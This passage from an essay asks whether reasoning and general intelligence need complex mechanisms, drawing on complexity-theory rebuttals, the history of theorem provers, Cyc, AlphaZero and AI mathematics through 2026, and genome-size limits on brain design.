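Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because the meaning of D changes. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the task description, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

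Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to image classification. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, would lead to the conclusion that no program can learn to classify those photographs. A neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also imply that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

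The gap is especially clear because the standard for success is only to beat chance, which is easy with the real distribution of human typing. Suppose the behaviour to predict is the next character a person types in English, out of 26 letters and a space. A program that always answers "space" is right almost a fifth of the time, compared with about 4% for a random guess.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the NP problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is hard in general, but if each condition involves only two values, a program can solve it quickly. So nobody can conclude that a particular SAT problem is hard without looking at its structure. Similarly, real learning methods have biases that suit particular data. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, learn well from photographs because their design suits the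 structure of natural images.

One could try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encrypting a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that failing at such a task would be neither surprising nor interesting. The example also wouldn't save the theorem as stated, because a program that failed on secret codes but did well in ordinary situations would easily beat chance overall.

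Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning can produce human-like AI. He published the rebuttal in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026 and returned to the subject the same year in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), which presents a dilemma based on evolution. If no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human language, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The LessWrong essay on AGI design chose the second option, but Guerzhoy considers it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ.

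The dilemma is effective against the broad claim that making a mind is intractable, but less so against the Ingenia Theorem itself, because the theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour and evolution had none. The dilemma can also be avoided, since an exponential amount of computation might have been feasible at the size of a human brain.

### Why worst-case hardness is not a bar

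Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* deals with the problems a mind has to solve once it exists. It responds to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued that AI would bring only small gains because most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they get bigger.

Gwern replies that the theorems about hardness usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which an intelligent agent rarely needs. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes, and no known method is fast in every case. Yet programs have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007, a program had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

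An agent can also use random choices, exploit regularities in its particular data, or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow barcodes on the floor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, said that robots could outdo us without solving every NP problem. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

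This is a strong reply to the claim that hard problems limit intelligence to a low level, but it gives mixed evidence on whether intelligence requires complex mechanisms. In the travelling salesman problem with randomly placed cities, the one-line rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city typically gives a route about 25% longer than the shortest possible. Getting within a small fraction of a percent takes much more elaborate software. Exploiting regularities can also require a special method for each kind of data, unless the agent learns these methods itself. A simple mind may therefore be able to find rough answers to a wide range of hard problems, but need more machinery or more learning to find more accurate ones.

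### Hard to find and complicated once found

Something simple can be hard to find, so even a correct proof that minds are hard to find would not show that they are complicated. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product, nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes. Yet each prime fits in a few lines of text, and anyone who has it can check it quickly. Conversely, anyone can produce a million random bits by flipping a coin, even though their description length is enormous.

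The Ingenia Theorem concerns how hard it is to find a suitable program. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard even though, in one of the two cases, a fast program within the size limit predicts every label. So even if Guerzhoy's objection failed, the theorem would not show that a mind needs a long description or many mechanisms.

The difficulty of finding an intelligent program rules out only extremely short programs, because a designer who could recognize success would find those by trying them all. Even 10^30 attempts would cover only programs of up to about 100 bits. A program that fills one page has about 20,000 bits, far too many for blind search, yet most people would still call it simple.

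Some things may be hard to find because they are complex. Abela, Cachia and Layfield, in *From P ?= NP to Practice*, suggest that fast algorithms for the hardest NP problems might exist but have descriptions too complex for unaided people to discover. If such an algorithm exists, however, then Levin search, which is short and already known, is also fast in the theoretical sense, because it is slower by only a constant factor. That factor is far too large in practice, so the suggestion makes sense only for algorithms that are fast enough to use, and nobody has shown that those would have to be long.

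## How complicated working reasoning programs have been

Programmers have been writing reasoning programs for about seventy years. These programs range from a few lines of code to systems that took thousands of person-years to build, and they are the most direct test of premise 1, that systems which reason well are complex.

### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". Newell and Simon's 1956 report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, described it as a complex information-processing system that relied on heuristics like those people use, rather than the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran.

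The program worked backwards from the statement it wanted to prove, using three main methods:

- **Substitution:** look for an axiom or an earlier theorem that turns into the goal when its variables are replaced.
- **Detachment:** to prove B, find a theorem of the form "if A then B" and make A the new goal.
- **Chaining:** to prove "if A then C", find a theorem "if A then B" and make "if B then C" the new goal.

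One of its theorems says that if p implies not-p, then p is false. The program could start from the axiom "if (A or A) then A" and replace A with not-p, which gives "if (not-p or not-p) then not-p". In this system "if p then q" is an abbreviation for "not-p or q", so the part in brackets means "if p then not-p", and the whole formula is the theorem.

To save time, the program first compared the rough shape of each theorem with that of the goal, for instance by counting variables, and skipped theorems that differed too much. It occasionally skipped one it needed.

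The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

In one of the earliest comparisons of this kind, a simpler, systematic algorithm did better than the Logic Theorist's collection of human-like heuristics. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that took formulas apart with a fixed set of rules for each connective until it could determine whether they were valid. It proved more than 200 of the propositional theorems in *Principia Mathematica* in about three minutes of computing time, though on a different computer from the one the Logic Theorist used. But propositional logic is an easy case, because a mechanical procedure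 can settle every formula in it.

### Deduction with one rule

Most mathematics needs first-order logic, which can also make statements about "every" object or "some" object. In 1965 J. A. Robinson showed that a program can do all its deductions in first-order logic with a single rule, resolution. The program first rewrites its premises as clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true. The rule is then:

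from (P or A) and (not-P or B), infer (A or B).

If P is false, the first clause makes A true, and if P is true, the second makes B true. When the clauses contain variables, the program looks for values that make the two copies of P match.

To prove a statement, the program assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. An example comes from Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Someone watches their daughter take her first step, and the program has to work out whether that person is smiling. If we call the parent Pat and the daughter Dana, the proof might start like this:

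1. Either y is not x's daughter, or y is x's child.
2. Either y is not x's child, or x loves y.
3. Either y is not x's daughter, or x loves y. (from lines 1 and 2)
4. Dana is Pat's daughter.
5. Pat loves Dana. (from lines 3 and 4)

Other premises say that people are happy when someone they love achieves something important, and that happy people smile. After several more steps the program contradicts its assumption that Pat is not smiling. (Not every parent loves their child, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument, not a proof.)

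Robinson proved that resolution is complete. If a statement follows from the premises, a program that applies the rule systematically will eventually derive a contradiction from the premises and the statement's negation. The program may run forever if the statement doesn't follow. So deduction in first-order logic needs very few mechanisms, but the early provers produced enormous numbers of true and useless clauses before they found anything interesting.

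### The turn to hand-written knowledge

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed artificial intelligence for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth of search. He thought programs did best in narrow areas, and only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about those areas. British funding for the field fell sharply after his report.

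Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, drew a similar lesson from his own successes. His group's DENDRAL program used chemists' rules to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He summed up the lesson as "knowledge is power", meaning that a program's competence comes mostly from its knowledge of the subject and much less from its method of inference.

If Feigenbaum was right, a good reasoner needs a long description but may still have few mechanisms. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended treatments for blood infections using about 500 rules. A single procedure applied them all, working backwards from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it. The researchers later removed MYCIN's rules, named the remaining program EMYCIN, and reused it with new rules for other subjects, including lung disease.

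### Cyc and its thousand reasoners

Cyc is the best case for the view that reasoning needs many mechanisms as well as a lot of knowledge. Doug Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand in a logical language. Its staff looked for facts that writers leave out because every reader knows them. The sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" makes sense only to a reader who knows that horses have heads and barns don't. By 2023 the team had spent about 2,000 person-years on tens of millions of these assertions.

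Cyc's language is more expressive than first-order logic because it allows statements about other statements, such as what one country hopes another believes. A general theorem prover could in principle reason with these statements directly, but it would be far too slow. So the team also stored the same knowledge in other formats and wrote a specialized reasoner for each. One precomputes everything that contains a given place, so it can confirm in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

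Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When it gets a problem, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress takes a step, and this repeats until Cyc finds an answer or runs out of time. If Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided long deductions, and often turned the experts' answer into another reasoner.

Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat reported that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team turned it off around 2013. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

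This is strong evidence because Cyc's designers had the simple method available and found it useless, and they didn't want a thousand mechanisms for their own sake. Lenat and Marcus describe the search for one fast, general reasoning algorithm as a trap the team had fallen into, and they think no such algorithm exists for a language as expressive as Cyc's.

But they haven't proved it, and Cyc's history shows only that people who wrote their shortcuts by hand needed a lot of them. A learning program might have found the shortcuts itself by noticing which long deductions kept recurring and storing the results.

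Some of Cyc's knowledge also turned out to be very compressible. Cyc would have needed around a hundred million separate rules to tell apart every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, such as moose and mice. The team instead gave it the biological classification of species and one rule: two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Because Cyc is proprietary, outsiders have difficulty judging how well it reasons. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm. Cyc is therefore a good example of a complicated reasoner, but its success is less certain.

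### Theorem provers a few lines long

In 1995 Bernhard Beckert and Joachim Posegga published leanTAP, a complete prover for first-order logic that consists of five short rules in the programming language Prolog. Given a set of statements, it tries to show that they cannot all be true:

1. For "A and B", assume both.
2. For "A or B", consider each case separately, and find a contradiction in both.
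3. For "every x has property P", assume P for a new, unspecified object, up to a fixed number of times.
4. If a simple statement contradicts an earlier one, this case is finished.
5. Otherwise, remember the statement and go on to the next.

Before the program runs, separate code rewrites the statements to eliminate the word "some". If the program fails, it raises the limit in rule 3 and starts again.

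Jens Otten and Wolfgang Bibel later wrote leanCoP, another complete prover, whose shortest version is 333 bytes, or about four lines of ordinary text. Both programs use Prolog's built-in ability to match expressions and to go back and try an alternative. A fair measure of their description length should therefore include a basic Prolog interpreter, but a programmer can write one in a few hundred lines.

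Vampire and E, two of the strongest theorem provers, each have on the order of a hundred thousand lines of code. Vampire has won the main first-order division of the field's annual competition almost every year since 2002, and E has usually been near the top. leanCoP has finished far behind both when it has competed, though it has solved many nontrivial problems.

Vampire's extra code is useful, but it doesn't let Vampire prove anything that leanCoP couldn't prove with unlimited time and memory. Much of it is there for speed, including special rules for reasoning about equality, indexes for finding relevant clauses among millions, tests for discarding redundant ones, and schedules that try many search strategies for a short time each. Premise 1 is true of these provers if they have to win competitions, but not if they only have to be able to find every proof.

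Learning can replace some of this hand-written guidance. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues took a prover of leanCoP's type, added almost no hand-written heuristics, and trained it on its own earlier proof attempts, using a large library of formal mathematics. It then solved over 40% more unseen problems than the untrained prover did with the same number of inference steps.

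### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

The theorem-proving team used a method similar to the one behind AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) using the same algorithm for all three. Its neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a, and an estimate v of the final result. Training then goes as follows:

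1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, mainly through moves that the network considers promising. The search produces an improved set of probabilities π(a).
2. At the end of the game, it records the result z as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty for large weights.

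The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second shrinks as the moves it rates highest get closer to those the search selects. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, so its learned guidance was much more selective.

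*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses game-playing programs to argue that some methods are much more general than others. A version of the first strong Go algorithm also broke records in chess, whereas Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't play checkers. The essay proposes judging a system's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows.

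Stockfish's later history is more mixed evidence. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and by 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation. But they kept a search procedure full of hand-made rules, and Stockfish has remained one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

DeepMind built AlphaProof by adapting AlphaZero's approach from games to mathematics. Its moves are proof steps in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, often in several versions. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from each proof that Lean accepted. For especially hard problems, it first generated many variations and practised on those.

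At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best high school students, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Another DeepMind program solved a geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while the contestants had nine hours in total.

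Part of AlphaProof's appeal was that Lean prevented it from learning from false proofs. In July 2025, one participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* described a move from AlphaZero-style search on machine-translated problems to simply teaching language models to write Lean.

### Reasoning from simple rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it made DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started with a language model that had already learned to predict text, then trained it to reason with no tree search and no examples of good reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, which a program could check, and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the right format.

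For each question, the model wrote a group of answers. The training method gave each answer i a score based on its reward r_i:

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

It then made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. For example, if 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, the correct answers score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.

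On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Nobody had written rules for this, and the model's designers added far fewer mechanisms than Cyc's did.

However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training started from a network with 671 billion weights that had already been trained on trillions of words, including many worked solutions. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models could often solve the same problems before this kind of training if they were given enough attempts. This suggests the rewards may mostly have taught the models to use methods they had already learned from text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was often hard to read, so DeepSeek added several more training stages to the version intended for users.

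In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language under the contestants' time limits, without Lean, the internet or any other tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no training specifically for the olympiad. Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, called the result impressive but asked how the model's design differed from its predecessors' and what data it was trained on, neither of which OpenAI had disclosed.

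### AI mathematics in 2026

Progress since then has been fast. FrontierMath is a set of expert-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the hardest level, Tier 4, in 2025, the best models could solve very few of its problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. FrontierMath problems require answers that a computer can check, and a model can get the right answer without a complete proof.

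AI systems have also started solving problems whose answers nobody knew. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July they had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. All ten came with Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

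On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the claimed proof shows the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in a finite time. The model took about 88 hours, plus 17 to translate the proof into Lean and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

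A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

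On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results followed one fixed procedure and averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

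About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

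Later in October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The conjecture is roughly that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve SAT problems whose conditions each involve three values grows exponentially with the number of values. If the disproof is right, some hard searches can be faster than most experts believed. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it would not show that P equals NP. The manuscript and a Lean proof are public, but in late October independent experts were still examining them. OpenAI also claimed a result about the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven prize problems, but a committee of physicists was holding back the 1,147-page proof until they were convinced it was correct.

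Even if many of these results turn out to be wrong, it is no longer plausible that a system needs hand-written rules of mathematics to reason well about mathematics. Nearly all the October results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The Navier–Stokes proof, however, came from a large swarm of agents. OpenAI hasn't released the model that produced these results, so outsiders can't measure how long or complicated its written program is.

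Some people see these successes as support for combining different mechanisms. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies increasingly see the key to general intelligence as combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision. Lenat and Marcus similarly proposed combining language models with formal reasoners like Cyc. A language model that uses Lean has an extra mechanism for checking proofs, but the 2025 olympiad model succeeded without one.

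### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs. This helps for a while, he wrote, but two general methods, search and learning, then overtake those programs by making better use of growing computing power. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

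Sutton described the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and for that reason wanted designers to stop writing those contents by hand and build only the methods that can discover and store this complexity. In his view, then, a simple written program learns a complex state.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* the same month. He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved to other parts of them. People designed the structure of convolutional networks, for example, to help them recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose a network's architecture and collect the data it learns from. He added that relying on ever more computation is expensive, and that computing power might not keep growing as it had.

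Brooks was right that general methods still contain a lot of human design. AlphaZero's designers, for example, had to know that search and self-play would suit board games. But the argument about complexity depends on how much design there is. Andrej Karpathy's llm.c project includes a program of about 1,000 lines that can train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without any machine-learning library. The program takes up a few hundred thousand bits. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, which take up about 4 billion bits at the usual precision, roughly 10,000 times as many as the program.

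The programs that companies use to train their best models are much longer than llm.c because they coordinate thousands of processors, filter data and run several stages of training. As with Vampire, a lot of this code is there for speed. Some of it may also make the models reason better, but companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how much.

### From existing programs to possible minds

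A single short program that reasons well would refute the claim that every good reasoner needs a long program, but examples of long programs can't prove it. The short theorem prover leanCoP refutes the claim for first-order deduction with unlimited time. AlphaZero is strong evidence against it for playing board games in practical time, since its designers gave it the rules and a general learning method but no strategy.

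Nobody has a comparable example for general intelligence. AlphaZero could practise in a perfect simulation of its world, which is not available for running a business or bringing up a child. Language models cover far more subjects, but they learned from text that humans wrote, so they acquired the results of a great deal of human thought. A short program that can learn from an existing civilization might not be able to get anywhere without one. (Most people would not get very far without one either.)

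Mathematics is also unusually well suited to learning from simple rewards, because a program can often check an answer or a proof. It's harder to check automatically whether a legal argument is wise or an apology was tactful. Even in computing, skills don't all advance together. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra's lead on mathematics benchmarks did not extend to software engineering.

How well reasoning programs have worked also depends on the computers of their time. When Lighthill wrote his report, general methods had produced little, but nobody could tell whether they were too simple or only lacked computing power and data. Learning methods that looked hopeless in 1973 succeeded with vastly more of both. It could also be a mistake to conclude today that simple learning methods are enough, if the remaining abilities turn out to need mechanisms that no amount of computation can replace.

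Finally, programs can have similar abilities but work very differently. Wang's program proved the same kind of theorem as the Logic Theorist without imitating how people look for proofs. Stockfish and AlphaZero both play far better chess than any human, but they contain quite different amounts of hand-written code. So even with a complete list of the mechanisms in today's best reasoning programs, we wouldn't know which ones a human mind uses, or which ones every mind must have.

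## What brains and genomes show

Humans have general intelligence, so the human brain is the best available test of how much built-in machinery general intelligence requires. A brain grows from a genome, the closest thing in biology to a written program, and biologists know how long the human genome is.

### The size of the genome

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, so two bits can encode it. The whole genome takes up about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc holds.

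A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Listing them would mean identifying the neuron at the far end of each one, which takes 37 bits per connection because there are 100 billion neurons to choose from. The list would be about 600,000 times as long as the genome, even without the strength of each connection. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate a similar gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone.

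The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection between them takes about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome could hold that table two thousand times over. The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, but humans have hundreds of millions of times as many neurons. A wiring list would not fit in the human genome, so it must contain rules for growing a brain.

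The genome probably contributes less than 750 megabytes of information. Stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places make up about 45% of the genome, and well over 90% of them have no function, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025). The biochemist Laurence Moran argues that 90% of the whole genome is junk, which would leave 75 megabytes. But a genome does nothing without an egg cell to read it, just as leanCoP does nothing without Prolog, so a strict measure would add whatever information the egg supplies.

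### Nielsen's estimate and the complete ape genomes

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, Michael Nielsen estimated a smaller quantity, the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains. He took the difference between the two genomes to be 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain, so he assumed half for the sake of argument. English text contains about one bit per letter, so the remaining 125 million bits are equivalent to 25 million words, or about thirty King James Bibles. Nielsen thought a group of specialists could understand that much between them, and he guessed that this genetic difference contains the most interesting principles of human thought.

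His figure for the difference came from an incomplete chimpanzee genome. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) published far more complete sequences for six ape species and found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another. According to The Panda's Thumb's reading of the data, the total difference between humans and chimpanzees is up to 14.9%. That is about 450 million base pairs, which Nielsen's arithmetic would convert to 450 million bits, or 90 million words.

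However, the same method finds differences of 8.8% among chimpanzees and up to 13.8% among gorillas. By Nielsen's arithmetic, the brains of two gorillas would differ by more than 400 million bits. Part of the difference also arises because software has trouble lining up repetitive DNA.

The figure is much lower when counting only single-letter differences in the parts of the genomes that line up. The original chimpanzee genome paper of 2005 reported 1.23%, or roughly 30 million letters. *MUMmer4*, which presents a program for comparing genomes, found 1.93%, or roughly 54 million letters, in newer versions of the genomes.

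These counts are not description lengths. Two bits specify a letter but not its position, and locating tens of millions of scattered changes takes another seven or eight bits for each. Repeated DNA, by contrast, makes the count too high. If a chimpanzee has an extra 10,000 letters that copy a neighbouring stretch, Nielsen's method gives 20,000 bits, but "copy this stretch to that place" takes fewer than 100. His estimate could therefore be much too high or much too low, but the limit for the whole genome still holds.

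The effect of a DNA change also depends little on its length. Most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are in DNA that doesn't code for proteins, and Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* quotes geneticists who explain that a small change in a regulatory region can have large consequences. Yoo and colleagues identified 3,268 regions that changed unusually fast in the human lineage, as well as human-specific genes that other researchers have linked to the frontal cortex. One of these genes, *NOTCH2NL*, appears to keep the cells that produce neurons dividing for longer. A change like that could give an animal a bigger cortex that works on the same principles as before.

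In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) thinks this is the usual pattern. He sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack. If he is right, Nielsen examined the wrong DNA, because most of the machinery for intelligence is in the DNA that humans share with other mammals.

### What the bound leaves open

The genome limits description length, but it has plenty of room for distinct mechanisms. Suppose Moran is right about junk DNA, half of the remaining 75 megabytes concerns the brain, and Minsky was right to expect four hundred principles. Each principle could still have about 94 kilobytes, nearly three hundred times the length of leanCoP. The genome's size is therefore the wrong measure to cite against Minsky.

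The limit means a mind doesn't have to start out nearly as complex as an adult brain. Most of that complexity has to appear later, and it can come from three sources.

Some of the brain's intricacy comes from rules repeated many times. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", given by Shuvaev and colleagues, produces a grid of any size. Repeating a rule like this can make a brain more intricate without increasing its description length, just as the Mandelbrot program produces intricate swirls.

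Chance makes the full description of a brain longer, but most of the added detail is useless. Identical twins have almost the same genome, yet the fine wiring of their brains differs.

Experience adds information that a mind can use. Zador gives the example of place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. In young rats, these cells form a map the first time the rats explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the rats have to learn what each map contains. Nobody has measured how much of an adult brain is innate and how much is learned.

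### Zador's case for innate structure

Zador's main claim is that animals learn less than people think. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

Artificial networks, by contrast, needed huge numbers of labelled examples. One system for answering questions about pictures learned from more than 10 million. A child asking a question every second, day and night, would take almost four months to get that many answers. Zador therefore thinks that much of what looks like fast learning comes from evolution, through wiring rules stored in the genome. He calls the compression this requires the "genomic bottleneck", and suggests that it helps by forcing the genome to keep rules that are useful in many situations.

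Zador's argument counts against the view that the newborn brain is a blank network with a short learning rule. It is less relevant to general intelligence, because a spider's ability to build webs doesn't help it solve unfamiliar problems. Humans are the best at solving such problems, and Zador describes them as outliers that spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

He also wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models with very general architectures have since learned a great deal of language and reasoning, although they read far more words than any child hears. Innate structure may therefore reduce the data needed for learning without being necessary for intelligence.

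### Networks that grow from a small genome

Shuvaev and Zador's team tested whether a small set of rules could encode a working skill. They used a small "genomic" neural network to generate the connections of a large one, which performed the task.

Every neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that guide growing nerve fibres. The genomic network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. Training repeated three steps:

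1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths.
3. Replace the large network's connections with the genomic network's version, and start again.

At the end, the researchers tested a large network that came straight from its genome, with no further training.

| Task | Compression | Score without further training | Score of a fully trained network |
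|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider (a video game) | about 3,500-fold | close to fully trained | n/a |
| HalfCheetah (a simulated running animal) | 4.9-fold | close to fully trained | n/a |

For the digits, a genome of 1,973 numbers replaced a network of 636,010. Shuffling the generated connections reduced the score to chance, so the genome had encoded their specific arrangement, not just a good range of strengths.

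Cheetahs with uncompressed networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. The genome from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as a full copy of the original connections did, although it contained 92 times fewer values. But the genome from handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognize clothing. In the photograph task, networks from a genome performed better at the start but did not learn any faster.

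These results show that a short description can produce a competent network. They fall far short of showing this for brains, where *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch between genome and wiring at a factor of a million or more. Each genome also encoded only one narrow skill, and the training method passed on what the large network had learned, which biological evolution cannot do. However, brains would need a genomic network that grows little as they get larger, and this design has that property because labels for ten billion neurons require only 34 binary digits each.

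Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, combined this idea with repetition. In one task, their network had to report whether the last *n* digits of a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, for every *n* up to a limit N. They added a copy of the same module each time N increased. With 80 neurons per module and N = 40, the links between modules contain about 243,000 connections. Training these connections directly takes more parameters as N grows, but a genomic network that generated them stayed nearly the same size. The finished network has dozens of parts but hardly more mechanisms than it had at the start. However, these were small memory tasks, and the links between modules could not simply be copies of one another.

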